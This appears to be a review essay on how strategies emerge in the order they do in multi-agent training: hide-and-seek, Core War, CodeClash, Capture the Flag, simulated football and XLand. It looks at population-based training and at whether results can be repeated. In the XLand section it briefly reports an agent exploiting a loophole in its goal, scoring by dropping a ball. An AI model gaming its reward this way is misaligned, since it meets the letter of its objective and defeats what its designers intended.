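One strategy can come before another because it makes the other useful, or because it is easier to find. Pretraining should weaken the second reason more. In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) had language models write and rewrite the programs that steer a pursuer and an evader in a game of tag. They argue that a model's prior knowledge lets it leap between strategies, such as from driving in a circle to following a sine wave. A reinforcement-learning agent usually has to make such a change in many small steps, each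 of which has to earn some reward. Phases that exist only because they are easy to find could therefore disappear.

The first reason is stronger, but it may not hold for a model that can plan ahead. A pretrained hider that knows what ramps are for could drag them out of reach in its first game, so ramp defence would come before ramp use, and ramp use might never appear. *AgentGarten* doesn't report whether any hider did this, but this is the clearest case where the 2019 order could fail for pretrained agents.

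### Ninety-six runs of Core War

A much larger set of runs comes from Core War, a programming game from 1984. Programs called warriors share a circular memory of 8,000 cells, and the machine executes one instruction from each in turn. Any warrior can overwrite any cell, including those that hold its opponent's code, and it wins by making the opponent run an instruction that stops it. Some warriors scatter such instructions through memory, some copy themselves to many places, and others search for the opponent before attacking.

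*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model GPT-4.1 mini to evolve warriors. Each run starts from a single human-written warrior. In every round, the method searches for a new warrior with the highest possible average fitness in battles against all the earlier ones, which stay fixed.

Warriors earn fitness by surviving. In a battle between two warriors, two points are spread evenly over the battle, and the warriors alive at each moment split the points for that moment. If one dies halfway through, it finishes with 0.5 points and the other with 1.5. Fitness is the average score over random starting positions in memory.

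The language model proposes new programs and modifies old ones, but it doesn't receive the results of the battles. The search keeps the best program it has found for each combination of how many parallel processes a program starts and how much memory it covers. An unusual program can therefore survive to be modified later, even if it is weak overall. The programs adapt through selection, much as in reinforcement learning, whereas the hide-and-seek agents adapt by studying their failures.

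Kumar and colleagues carried out 96 independent runs, each starting from a different human-written warrior, and compared the runs by the behaviour and code of the warriors they produced. They measured behaviour by recording each evolved warrior's scores against 317 human-written warriors that it had not met in training. To compare code, they converted each program's text into a list of numbers that represents its content.

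The runs converged weakly in behaviour, with the spread of behaviour scores between them shrinking over the rounds, but their programs stayed as different from one another as before. The convergence does not show up in every run, and the researchers could see it only by pooling many runs. According to the curve they fitted, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

This result suggests that contests can lead runs with different starting points to similar results, but it still doesn't establish a common order of strategies. Two warriors can earn similar scores with different tactics, and some of the narrowing may come from more warriors beating the same weak opponents. The researchers did not label strategy phases or check whether, say, self-copying came after bombing in each run. Since every run began from a different opponent, the experiment also can't isolate the effect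 of the seed.

Facing older opponents reduced cycling, so pretrained models still need a stock of them. Kumar and colleagues counted sets of three warriors in which each beats the next, as in rock-paper-scissors. The number of these cycles fell by 77% when each new warrior had to face the previous ten champions instead of only the latest one.

Recall of published strategies is less of a concern in Core War than in hide-and-seek. Warriors that GPT-4.1 mini wrote in a single attempt beat only 1.7% of human warriors on average, even though its instructions included a manual and example programs. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to how little of Core War's programming language appears in training data. Most of the later warriors' strength must therefore have come from the search.

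### Ten tournaments from the same start

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to changing only the seed because it repeated each match-up. Eight language models competed in pairs in six programming games, and each pair played ten 15-round tournaments per game. Before each round, both models revised their programs. They could read records of earlier battles but not the opponent's code, and they remembered only what they had written into their own files.

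For BattleSnake, a survival game on a grid, Yang and colleagues compared the ten programs that the same model had written by the same round against the same opponent. On a scale where 1 means identical text, the round 1 programs by OpenAI's o3 had an average similarity of 0.63 and those by GPT-5 had 0.41. The programs generally grew less alike with every round. The researchers compared only code, however, and the Core War runs show that programs can behave increasingly alike even when their code differs.

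There was also little sign of the exchange of strategy and counterstrategy that drives an autocurriculum. In two-player Core War, the winner changed from one round to the next only 18.2% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model overall, won 71% of all rounds but less than a third of those that followed a loss. Yang and colleagues read this as a failure to adapt, though part of the drop arises because a model that has just lost is more likely to be facing a strong opponent. Their other evidence also suggests that models often weren't responding to their opponents' strategies. For every model outside the Claude family, more than 65% of rounds contained edits that nothing in the model's tests or the battle records justified.

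These were models of 2025. GPT-6 Astra is about a year newer, so the failure rates may not apply to it.

### Which measurements still work

The order of phases is still worth measuring, but researchers should record both the order in which ideas first appear in the notes and the order in which they first work in play. The number of phases reached is also still worth measuring, though a missing phase may appear later. Reaching all six would be less impressive than in 2019 if the model had seen them listed during pretraining.

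Onset times measured in episodes don't carry over to pretrained models. Rounds can still be compared between runs that use the same model, instructions and game, but a newer model would need new runs. The seed no longer sets the network's starting point, but chance still affects the layouts, the model's choices and what goes into the early notes. Since later agents read those notes, a mistaken lesson from round 1 could influence the rest of the run.

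The main practical advantage of pretrained models is that runs are easier to repeat. Showing that an order holds at least 95% of the time requires 59 matching runs, which would have taken OpenAI's system months. In the new hide-and-seek, each run has ten rounds of five games, so 59 runs come to 2,950 games. But if one model plays them all, every run depends on the same training text, and their agreement could reflect that text as easily as what the game requires. Using several different models and changing the rules between sets of runs would help to separate the two explanations.

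## Capture the Flag and simulated football

Many runs of one pretrained model may agree only because they share the same training text. Agents that start from random networks can also share what they learn, if the training method lets them copy one another. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained agents this way for Capture the Flag and for two versions of simulated football. Each team has two players, so researchers can measure when agents learn individual skills, such as finding the flag or running with the ball, separately from when they learn teamwork.

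### Copying the better agents

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues developed population-based training in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) to tune the settings that control learning, such as the size of each update. The method trains many agents at once. Each agent learns in the usual way for a while and then compares its results with another agent's. If it is clearly worse, it copies the better agent's network and settings, changes some of the settings slightly at random, and continues learning.

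A toy example in the same paper shows what copying adds. The aim is to find two numbers that maximise

$$Q = 1.2 - (\theta_0^2 + \theta_1^2)$$

starting with both at 0.9. The learner can't work on *Q* directly. Its setting lets it shrink either θ₀ or θ₁, but not both. Two members that never change their settings each bring one number to zero and get stuck at 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. A member that copies a network in which θ₀ is already zero, and then trains under the setting that shrinks θ₁, can approach 1.2. It has combined progress that two members made separately.

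In a competitive game, members of the population are also one another's opponents and teammates, so copying changes whom an agent plays with and against as well as how it plays. The method's inventors acknowledge that it is greedy, because it keeps whichever members perform best at the time of comparison, even if a weaker one would later have surpassed them.

### The game, the maps and the rewards

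Jaderberg and colleagues released their Capture the Flag results as a preprint in 2018 and published them in *Science* in 2019. The game is a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. To score, a player picks up the flag in the opponents' base by touching it and carries it back to its own team's flag, which must be in place. Players can tag opponents, who drop any flag they are carrying and return to their own base after a delay. The team that owns a dropped flag can return it by touching it, and the other team can pick it up again. The agents get the same kind of screen image as a human player and choose an action 15 times a second.

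Every match takes place on a randomly chosen map. The indoor maps are newly generated mazes of rooms and corridors, and the outdoor maps come from a set of 1,000 hilly landscapes. The designers rotated the indoor maps at random so that agents could not use the sky to find their way. Agents therefore can't win by memorising routes and have to learn navigation that works on maps they have never seen.

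For each match, the software picked one of the population's 30 agents at random and then three others, favouring those close to the first in strength. An agent that the first would beat five times in six was about a seventh as likely to be picked as one of equal strength.

Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing, because a single result after 4,500 actions reveals almost nothing about which actions helped. The researchers therefore gave each agent internal rewards for 13 events, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent or letting the other team score. They fixed which events counted as good or bad, but each agent began with random weights between 0.1 and 10. An agent that copied a stronger one also copied its weights, and each weight then had a 5% chance of going up or down by 20%, so doubling a weight took at least four increases.

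In hide-and-seek the reward never changed, so new behaviour had to come from learning or from the opponents. In Capture the Flag, new behaviour can also appear because selection has changed what the agents are rewarded for.

### The course of training

Jaderberg and colleagues divide the 450,000 training games into three phases. Each phase is a period in which several behaviours occur together, whereas a phase in hide-and-seek is a single dominant strategy.

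Early in training, the agents' largest rewards were for picking up the opponents' flag. They also learned to camp at the opponents' base, waiting for the flag to reappear so they could take it again. Midway through training, they followed their teammates most often, a behavior they later dropped. Towards the end, they defended their home base more. By then, the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the opponents score had both doubled relative to the other rewards, while the reward for picking up the flag had shrunk.

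The order of the phases depends on whether one dates a behaviour by its first appearance or its peak. The researchers write that defence of the home base "resurges" late in training, so it must also have occurred earlier. It may therefore have first appeared before teammate following, although it peaked last.

To identify these behaviours, the researchers cut recorded games into two-second clips. They described each of a clip's 30 steps with 56 yes-or-no facts, including which room the agent was in, whether it could see its teammate and who held each flag. One network compressed each clip into 128 numbers, and a second could reconstruct the clip from them. A clustering method then sorted 400,000 clips into 32 groups, and the researchers named the groups they could recognise.

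All the clips come from matches against the same scripted opponents, so a rise in the share of home defence must come from a change in the agents themselves. This helps with timing, but we can't tell from these matches whether agents in the training games were defending more because their opponents attacked better. The number of groups is also a choice. A tactic that takes longer than two seconds, such as camping, shows up as a sequence of groups.

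Judged by how often each of the 32 behaviours occurred, the agents resembled human players most after 200,000 games, less than halfway through training. After that, their mix of behaviours moved away from the human one.

The researchers tried to read 200 facts from the network, made up of 40 questions each asked about five moments, from shortly before the present to shortly after it. Facts about the bases and the flag became readable before facts about the teammate, which matches the clips, where camping appears before teammate following. In the finished agent, four neurons each predicted the answer to one question with more than 97% accuracy, compared with two neurons in an agent trained only against itself with hand-set rewards.

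### One population of thirty

The timeline appears to come from a single population. Jaderberg and colleagues present one set of curves for their agent and report no repeat of the training run. The spreads they show, such as the one for the learning rate, are across the population's 30 members. They trained on indoor and outdoor maps in separate series of experiments, so they probably had at least two populations of the full agent, but they don't show whether the phases occurred at the same points in training in both.

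Thirty agents that copy one another can't count as 30 runs, so the timeline carries only the weight of a single run.

The course of training also depends on the design of the network. The full agent has a fast part that updates at every step and a slow part that updates only every 5 to 20 steps. When pairs of agents collected flags without opponents, pairs with both parts averaged 37 flags a match, compared with 23 for pairs without the slow part. The researchers observed camping only in agents with both parts. A different network might therefore have produced a timeline without a camping phase, even in the same game with the same seed.

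### Football with simple bodies

In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) trained a population of 32 agents to play two-a-side football. A player is a sphere with two fixed arms and a box for a head. It can move forwards or backwards, turn and jump, and it kicks by spinning so that its arms hit the ball. The match ends with the first goal or after 45 seconds. Each match has four agents drawn at random from the population, so no agent has a regular partner.

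The agents received rewards for goals and small rewards for moving towards the ball and for sending it towards the opponents' goal. Neither of these small rewards encourages passing. Selection changed the reward weights during training, as in Capture the Flag. The reward for moving towards the ball soon lost importance. The penalty for conceding a goal fell towards zero and rose again near the end, which the researchers interpret as the agents learning to score first and defend later. Defence may have come late in both games because agents can learn little from a penalty for conceding while few opponents can score.

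The researchers measured individual play by how fast players ran towards the ball, and teamwork by how often teammates were at least five metres apart and how often they passed. At first the players chased the ball and crowded around it, but later they spread out. The total number of passes stayed flat throughout training, but passes of more than ten metres became much more common, while long interceptions did not.

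The football study also tested what the players paid attention to by changing one thing a player observed, such as its teammate's position, and measuring how much its choice of action changed. The ball had a strong influence from early on. The influence of the other players' positions levelled off, then increased after about 5 billion steps. Between 5 and 20 billion steps, the teammate's position had more influence than either opponent's.

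The clearest sign of teamwork comes from a staged situation. One player has the ball, both opponents stand in front of it in the middle of the pitch, and a teammate waits on the left or the right. The researchers ran 100 such games for each side and counted passes and interceptions in the first 100 steps:

| Stage of training | Passes, teammate on one side / on the other | Interceptions, same order |
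|---|---|---|
| 5 billion steps | 0 / 31 | 100 / 90 |
| 80 billion steps | 76 / 56 | 24 / 27 |

The young player always tried to dribble through, wherever its teammate stood, so its 31 passes on one side were probably accidental results of its preferred route. This test shows that passing arose between 5 and 80 billion steps, but not when within that range, because the table compares only two moments.

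Liu and colleagues trained several versions of their agent and repeated one experiment with three seeds. In all three runs, the critic's learning rate and the setting that encourages random exploration changed similarly. However, they show only the settings for these runs, not the play, so it is unknown whether the agents moved from chasing the ball to passing at the same time in each run.

### Football with jointed bodies

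The later study, *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021), gave the players human-like bodies with 56 controllable joints, so they had to learn even to stand up. Training had three stages. The players first learned to imitate recordings of human footballers' movements. They then practised four drills: following a moving target, dribbling, shooting and kicking to a target. Finally, they played two-a-side matches in a population of 16. The designers chose the order of these stages, so it isn't evidence of which skills agents would acquire first by themselves. An autocurriculum operates only in the last stage, where players who have already learned a range of movements learn from playing one another.

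The researchers found two phases within that last stage. During the first 24 hours, or 1.5 billion steps, the players learned to get up, run and keep the ball. After six hours they recovered from 80% of their falls. Teamwork got worse at first. Both teammates rushed at the ball, so exactly one of them was within two metres of it less of the time. After about five hours, the ball's position influenced a player's actions 40 times as much as its teammate's position, and 700 times as much as either opponent's.

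In the second phase, the players began to divide the work. By the end of training, after 80 billion steps, a team had exactly one player near the ball more than 85% of the time, and the other often ran upfield to receive a pass. The ball's influence was now less than five times the teammate's. Passes made up 6% of touches, and about 40% of them travelled more than ten metres. In a similar staged situation, the player with the ball kicked it towards its teammate's side 60% of the time, up from less than 50% early in training.

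Kicking at random would score about 50% on this test, so the 60% figure is modest, and the division of labour is stronger evidence of teamwork. The measure of division of labour also gives a usable boundary between the phases because it falls and then rises, while passing increases too gradually to mark one. The first phase lasted less than 2% of training, so a researcher who recorded play only once a week would have missed it.

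Liu and colleagues trained three independent populations, each with its own random starting networks and its own drills. All three used the same movement module from the first stage and reached similarly high skill ratings. However, the researchers describe the two phases only once and don't give the boundary between them for each population.

Three populations trained without the skills from the drills differed much more. In two of them, the players learned to roll across the pitch instead of running. In the third they ran, but moved the ball by falling on it and hitting it with their hands. The bad habit a population acquired evidently depended on chance, and copying did not correct it in any of the three. The drills therefore speed up training and also remove a point at which runs would otherwise diverge.

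### Adding skills and answering opponents

| Game | Agents in the population | Populations behind the phases | Earlier play | Later play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag | 30 | apparently one | taking the flag, camping at the opponents' base | following teammates, then defending the home base |
| Football, simple bodies | 32 | apparently one | chasing the ball | spreading out, long passes |
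| Football, jointed bodies | 16 | three trained, phases described once | getting up, running, chasing the ball | dividing the work, passing |

In all three cases, individual skill came before teamwork. This is partly because teamwork requires individual skill, since a player that can't aim its kicks can't make use of a well-placed teammate. Measuring play only against fixed opponents also makes the steady accumulation of skills easy to see, because a skill that works against them keeps working.

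Footballers who learn to pass still need to run, get up and dribble, so the second phase builds on the skills of the first. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, the seekers needed a new method once hiders locked up the ramps. Running would help against almost any opponent, while climbing a ramp helps only against hiders in a fort. An agent could probably learn most of the individual football skills against opponents that never improved, as it does in the drills.

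In simulated football, a team's results depend partly on which opponent it faces. Liu and colleagues played ten earlier teams of simple-bodied players against one another and picked out three with a method that gives no weight to teams that add nothing to the comparison. Team A avoided defeat against B in 59.7% of matches, B against C in 71.1%, and C against A in 65.3%. Those percentages include draws, so alone they don't prove that the teams beat one another in a circle. But the method gave weight to all three, which it would not have done if one of them had been better than the other two. Football is therefore partly cyclic, and more training need not make a team better against every opponent. Behaviours did not all accumulate steadily in Capture the Flag either, where teammate following mostly disappeared after its peak.

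### What selection hides

Copying makes the agents in a population alike, which affects the evidence about when they learned each skill. In the simple-bodied game, an agent could copy another's network if its estimated chance of beating that agent fell below 47%, a gap of only about 21 Elo points. It could do this after every 0.4 billion steps of learning, and a copied network could itself be copied after the same interval. If each agent with a new skill passes it to one other per interval, the skill spreads from one agent to all 32 in five intervals, or 2 billion steps. This is 2.5% of the total, so the agents would seem to have learned the skill almost together on a plot of the whole training run.

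Jaderberg and colleagues limited how often agents could copy one another, to keep the population from becoming uniform too early. They still list the difficulty of keeping a population diverse as a limitation of their Capture the Flag method.

Between populations, copying hides variation because a population needs only one discoverer. If *T*₁ to *T*₃₀ are the times at which 30 agents would each have found a skill alone, the population finds it at

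$$T_{\text{population}} = \min(T_1, T_2, \dots, T_{30})$$

plus the time it takes to spread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lone agent is equally likely to learn to pass on any day between day 10 and day 110. Lone agents then take 60 days on average, with a standard deviation of 29 days. A population of 30 takes 13 days on average, with a standard deviation of 3. Someone who compared a few populations would think that the skill arrives on schedule, although two lone agents could easily be two months apart.

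A population can reduce the ratios between discovery times less than it reduces the gaps. Suppose the discovery is a rare accident that is equally likely on every day of training. If a lone agent waits 60 days on average, the standard deviation is also 60 days, while for a population both are 2 days. The gaps shrink thirtyfold, but one population may still take three times as long as another. Both calculations assume that the agents learn independently. In practice they play against each other, so when one starts passing, the others have a reason to learn to stop passes.

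Selection can hide differences in order too. An agent that learned to pass before it could run well would probably lose to agents that learned to run first, and the software would overwrite it. The curves would then show only the order of the lineage that survived. The skill curve for the jointed-body game also leaves out slow learners, because the researchers calculated each population's rating from its three best players.

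Studies of final performance also find that populations vary less than separate runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten training runs of a simulated running robot that differed only in their seed. Averaging the runs in two groups of five gave learning curves so different that a standard test treated them as results of different methods. In *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (2019), five runs of population-based training gave more consistent results than five runs of random search, which tries settings without copying. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) repeated its training of a population of eight language models once, and the second population performed about as well as the first. None of these comparisons concerns the order or onset of strategies, and the rolling footballers show that populations can still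 settle on different strategies.

To measure the variation that copying hides, researchers would have to log which agents copied which and when each agent first showed a skill, including agents that were later overwritten. They would also need more populations, but training 59 populations of jointed footballers at six weeks each would take almost seven years on the same machines. Repeating only the first phase 59 times, at a day each, would take about two months, not counting the drills.

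## XLand

In Capture the Flag and simulated football, each population of agents learned a single game. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021) describes another DeepMind group's attempt to train agents that could play almost any game within one simulated world, called XLand. These agents face new games throughout training, so no single strategy can dominate their play the way fort building dominated hide-and-seek. This makes it less clear what a strategy phase would be.

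### Worlds, goals and co-players

An XLand task combines a world, a game and a set of other players. A generator assembles each world from floor tiles and ramps at different heights, then scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs across it. A 9-by-9 grid of tiles allows more than 10¹⁶ layouts. Players see first-person images and can carry objects. Each has one gadget, which either freezes an object for five seconds or "tags" an object or player, removing it for three seconds.

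Each player has a goal built from simple facts about who or what is near, on, holding or seeing something else. In hide-and-seek, one player's goal is to see the opponent, and the other's is to stay out of the opponent's sight. Some goals can be met in more than one way, such as by holding a purple sphere or standing near a yellow cube. A player earns 1 point for each step in which its goal is met, and a game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes. Agents receive their own goal as input but not the other players' goals or their own reward, so they have to infer from the images whether they have succeeded.

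XLand agents train with a pool of co-players that never includes their current selves. The pool starts with one agent that does nothing and one that acts at random, and the best agent joins it after each generation of training. The opponents therefore improve in jumps, whereas in OpenAI's hide-and-seek both teams changed with every update.

### Filtering the tasks

Most randomly generated tasks are too hard or too easy to teach an agent anything. For each candidate task, the software estimates how the agent and a player that acts at random would do by having each play ten games. The agent trains on the task only if it passes three tests:

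1. The agent does not already score highly too often.
2. The agent beats the random player by a set margin often enough.
3. The random player scores poorly.

In Stooke and colleagues' example thresholds, the random player must average less than 5 points, the agent must beat it by more than 2 points in all ten games, and the agent must never score more than 450. A task would pass if the random player scored nothing and the agent scored between 20 and 200. It would be too hard if the agent scored nothing in even one of the ten games, and too easy if the agent later scored 460 in one.

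Population-based training adjusts these thresholds and the size of the learning updates. An agent copies another only if the other does at least as well on each of several measures, and it also copies the other's current set of tasks.

### Five generations

Each generation starts with new networks. In addition to learning from reward, they are trained for the first 4 billion steps to imitate the previous generation's best agent, except at moments when they have just earned a reward. After that, they learn from reward alone.

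In the first two generations, the designers rewarded an agent for meeting its goal, then for undoing it, then for meeting it again. This encouraged agents to disturb the world, whereas an agent trained on the ordinary reward may leave things alone if it can't tell whether it is already scoring. The software also selected agents in these generations by participation, the share of tasks in which they scored at all. From the third generation on, agents trained on the ordinary reward, and selection favoured high scores across many games.

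Points can't be compared directly between games, because 300 may be excellent in one and poor in another. The researchers therefore divide an agent's result by the best that their reference agents can achieve with the same goal:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent's average reward}}{\text{best average reward of any mix of reference agents}}$$

Both averages are against the most difficult opponents in the reference set. If an agent averages 300 points and the best mix averages 400, the agent scores 75%. The researchers then rank the games from the agent's worst to its best. The worst tenth of its games fall below the 10th percentile score, so a specialist that fails at many games has a low 10th percentile.

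The test set had 11,746 tasks, with games and worlds that the agents had not met in training. Stooke and colleagues give these figures for two of the five generations:

| End of generation | Participation | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| 5 | 95% | 82% | 112% |

The median can exceed 100% because the reference agents for the test set were fixed in advance, and the final agent outscored them. It earned some reward in every test task that a human could solve. In the table, agents first learned to earn some reward in almost every game and then learned to score well, but the designers chose that order by rewarding exploration first.

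DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that each agent in the last generation experienced 200 billion steps and 3.4 million different tasks, drawn from about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. Stooke and colleagues report that each agent runs at 50,000 steps a second, so 200 billion steps take about 46 days.

### Tools and trial and error

The researchers tested what the agents had learned on 42 hand-built tasks kept out of training. In one, the agent has to get near a purple pyramid on an upper floor that no ramp reaches. The training generator never produced such a world. The agent searches around a block and starts throwing objects. After roughly five seconds, a slab lands with one end on the upper floor. The agent freezes it, walks up it and reaches the pyramid.

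Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the throwing may be a general habit of stirring things up when the agent doesn't know what to do. Videos show the same agents reaching the pyramid in several other ways. They fail when they have to build more than one ramp, and when the object lies across a chasm, they fall in. The evidence supports a weaker claim about ramp use than in OpenAI's game, where seekers reliably fetched a ramp and placed it against a fort.

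Trial and error is easiest to see in a puzzle with three cubes. The black and yellow cubes must both be near the purple one but not near each other, so the purple cube has to go in the middle. The agent pushes the cubes together, looks at the result and rearranges them repeatedly. After about 50 seconds it happens on the right arrangement and stops. It can't see its reward, so it must have some way of recognising success. In support of this, the researchers could tell from its internal activity, with at least 80% accuracy, whether it was currently scoring.

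Both cases come from finished agents, so they don't date the behaviour. The clearest comparison over time is between the final agents of the fourth and fifth generations:

| Task | Generation 4 | Generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | moves about erratically | moves away from the seeker, often to the far side of a platform |
| Seeking | stops once it sees the hider | keeps following close behind |
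| Capture the flag | often can't find its way home | usually brings the cube back |
| Keeping a ball off the bottom of a slope without holding it | lifts and drops it, scoring while it falls | throws it up the slope and blocks it with its body |

Lifting and dropping the ball exploits a loophole in the goal. The later agent replaced this tactic with a better one, although no opponent had made the loophole unusable.

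### Cooperation and conflict with copies

The researchers also saved 13 versions of the final generation's agent, one every 10 billion steps, and had each pair of versions play 1,000 games.

One of the games was a version of chicken, in which each player can cooperate or try to dominate. Dominating scores highest against a player that cooperates, but if both try it, neither scores. The longer the agent had trained, the more often it cooperated when playing a copy of itself. Later versions tended to dominate when playing very early ones.

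The rules of this XLand version may explain this. A player that cooperates scores only when the other player looks at a certain yellow pyramid. To dominate, it must look at the pyramid while the other player does not. An untrained partner may rarely look at the pyramid, so dominating is the practical choice. Stooke and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that cooperation requires two capable players. The cooperation may therefore reflect growing competence rather than a change in how the agent treats others.

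A second game tested whether agents avoid conflict. One player could put either a purple or a yellow sphere, both equally distant, on its floor, while the other player needed the yellow one. The more training the agent had, the more often it took the purple sphere and left the yellow one, although this did not increase its average reward. The researchers ran all of these games in a single world, so the preference could depend partly on that layout.

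Saving versions 10 billion steps apart also limits how precisely changes can be dated. Several behaviours could appear and even disappear in that interval, which is about 11 million XLand games.

### Back and forth without a rival

The saved versions also played hide-and-seek, and newer versions were generally better in both roles. The researchers then worked out which versions a hider and a seeker should choose to do best against each other, and repeated this as they included later versions. At first, the best hider was always the newest version, while the best seeker remained the very first. Then the seekers improved while the best hider stayed the same, and the side that was improving switched several times.

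This looks like the exchange of strategy and counter-strategy in OpenAI's game, but these versions had never trained against each other, and hide-and-seek was not among the training games. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the skills came from other tasks. For example, an agent might have had the goal of seeing another player who was trying to do something unrelated. Hiding and seeking could then improve at different times without one causing the other to improve.

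Alternating improvement is therefore not enough to show an autocurriculum. In OpenAI's game, there is stronger evidence because hiders responded to specific threats, for example by locking away the ramps that seekers had begun to use. The XLand results show which side improved, but not what each version did differently.

### What sets the order

A phase in XLand could mean a generation, a change in the mix of training tasks, or the period after the agent first becomes competent at some test task. Generations have exact boundaries, but the designers set them. Becoming competent fits the usual idea of a phase better, though a new network can acquire a skill by imitating its teacher. Researchers can therefore date the discovery of a skill only from the first generation that shows it.

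The task filter also pushes learning to run roughly from easy to hard, and would do so even if the other players never changed. If a task can be won only by building a ramp and the agent has never built one, both the agent and the random player score nothing, so the filter rejects the task. The agent then gets no practice at it until it can occasionally succeed by luck or with skills learned on other tasks.

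From the third generation on, the agents' training shifted towards stronger opponents, more competitive games and goals with fewer options. The researchers call this shift "purely emergent" because nobody programmed the system to favour such tasks, but the filter that selects training tasks probably causes much of it. The filter drops a task once the agent scores highly, and strong opponents keep scores down, so tasks with strong opponents stay in the pool longer.

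An earlier experiment by the same group shows that tasks can become more complex without an opponent. It began with one agent looking for an object in an open room. The software repeatedly altered the room and kept a new version only if the agent scored in at least one but fewer than half of 100 games. The resulting worlds had long routes, forks and hidden objects.

To measure how much each part of the training contributes, Stooke and colleagues removed some of them in turn:

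- Without the task filter, the 10th-percentile score fell by about 65%.
- Without population-based training, the best agent's score fell by about 20%.
- When they kept the fourth generation running for as long as the fifth, the fifth still did better.

These experiments clearly show that the filter matters a great deal, but none freezes the pool of opponents. The last one changes two things at once, giving the fifth generation both a teacher and a new opponent that the fourth lacked. How much of the order comes from rivalry is still unknown.

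### One chain of generations

Stooke and colleagues don't report repeating the five-generation process with other seeds. The shaded bands in their comparisons show the best and worst agents within a population, and those agents copy one another, so they aren't independent runs. Their shorter experiments included a new run from scratch that reached 84% participation after 16 billion steps. This suggests the early rise in participation can be repeated, but it doesn't show whether tool use, trial and error and cooperation would appear in the same order again.

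DeepMind writes that the agents' behaviours "often appear to be accidental" but occur consistently. The videos of different routes to the pyramid show the same agents each time, so the behaviours are consistent from game to game. A second chain of generations might learn to experiment before learning to cooperate, or the reverse, and the published evidence doesn't rule out either order.

The filter holds back hard tasks in every run, which gives some reason to expect the runs to be similar. But the thresholds change at random and the best agent of each generation teaches the next, so an early chance difference could also be passed on to every later generation.

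### Adapting within minutes

Trial and error was a by-product of training in the 2021 tasks, but it became the main aim in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer et al., 2023). The paper introduced the Adaptive Agent, trained and tested in a new version of XLand that added "production rules", which turn objects into other objects when certain conditions are met. An agent may have to work out these rules by experiment. It can attempt a task several times, and it keeps its memory when the world resets between attempts.

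Bauer and colleagues found that their trained agent adapts to unfamiliar 3D problems about as quickly as humans do. Within a single task, it first explores by forming and testing guesses, then exploits what it has learned. Researchers can check this order thousands of times with one trained agent, which they can't do for the order in which an agent acquires skills during training.

The agent's ability to adapt also depended on the size of its network, the length of its memory and the richness of its training tasks. Any of these could change how many skills the agent learns in a run, so a difference between two XLand runs could be attributed to the seed only if the runs matched in all three.

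Smaller environments make such repeats more practical. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes MAESTRO, a method that chooses the arena and the opponent together. It selects combinations with high regret, where the learner falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. As training went on, the chosen arenas gained more walls in a laser-tag game, and the tracks gained sharper turns in a racing game. Samvelyan compared MAESTRO with other methods over ten seeds in laser tag and five in racing. Those comparisons measure how well the agents play, so they are better evidence that the method works than that the arenas get harder in the same order every time.

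## Why order can hold while timing varies

No published run of hide-and-seek shows the phases out of order, but the phases began at very different times when researchers changed the arena or the training. Much of the fixed order arises because several strategies are useful only as responses to other strategies.

### Which orders are possible at all

The dependence among the six phases looks like this, where each arrow means that the earlier phase gives agents a reason to learn the later one:

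chasing → fort building → ramp use → ramp defence → box surfing → surf defence

Baker and colleagues say that every strategy creates a new pressure, which amounts to accepting all five arrows. Six phases can occur in 720 orders, and each accepted arrow rules out some. The table adds the arrows from firmest to weakest.

| Arrow added | Reason | Orders left |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 720 |
| ramp use → ramp defence, and box surfing → surf defence | each defence answers one attack | 180 |
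| fort building → ramp use | a ramp pays off mainly against a closed shelter | 60 |
| ramp defence → box surfing | seekers with a free ramp don't need to surf | 6 |
| chasing → fort building | running away stops working once seekers chase well | 1 |

The chance that two more runs would repeat the first run's order was given earlier as about 1 in 518,000, which is correct only if all 720 orders are equally likely. If only six orders are possible, and equally likely, the chance is 1 in 36. If only one is possible, the runs are bound to match. Three matching runs are therefore much weaker evidence than they seem. They mostly confirm that agents don't defend against attacks that no agent has tried.

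The two arrows from an attack to its defence also depend partly on naming. If hiders happened to lock the ramps before any seeker had climbed one, a researcher would probably call this aimless play rather than ramp defence. That part of the order would therefore hold in almost any run, whatever the agents did.

The arrow from forts to ramps is more meaningful, but forts only give seekers a reason to use a ramp. XLand's agents propped a slab against an upper floor without ever meeting a fort builder, and a seeker trained at Tsinghua University learned to use a ramp against a hider that never changed. Both still needed something worth climbing, which in hide-and-seek is usually a fort. The last arrow in the table, which puts chasing and running before forts, is the least secure. Hiders earn reward for staying out of sight even when the seekers wander at random, so a fort would help them from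 the first game. Chasing and running probably come first only because they take fewer correct actions to discover.

### Discovery as a random wait

Prerequisites explain why the order holds but not how long each step takes. A simple model can illustrate how much the timing could vary, but nobody has fitted it to data from individual runs.

Suppose that agents find each strategy by a lucky accident, that the accident is equally likely in every episode, and that the search for one strategy starts only when the previous strategy is in place. Each wait then follows an exponential distribution, which, as in the football example, has a standard deviation as large as its mean. The gaps that Baker and colleagues report between the phases can serve as the mean waits. The fourth discovery, box surfing, then comes on average after

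$$25 + 75 + 10 + 270 = 380 \text{ million episodes}$$

If the waits are independent, their variances add up, so the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{25^2 + 75^2 + 10^2 + 270^2} \approx 282 \text{ million episodes}$$

The same calculation gives a range for each phase, in millions of episodes:

| Phase | Mean onset | Standard deviation | Earliest tenth of runs | Latest tenth of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
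| Fort building | 25 | 25 | before 3 | after 58 |
| Ramp use | 100 | 79 | before 24 | after 203 |
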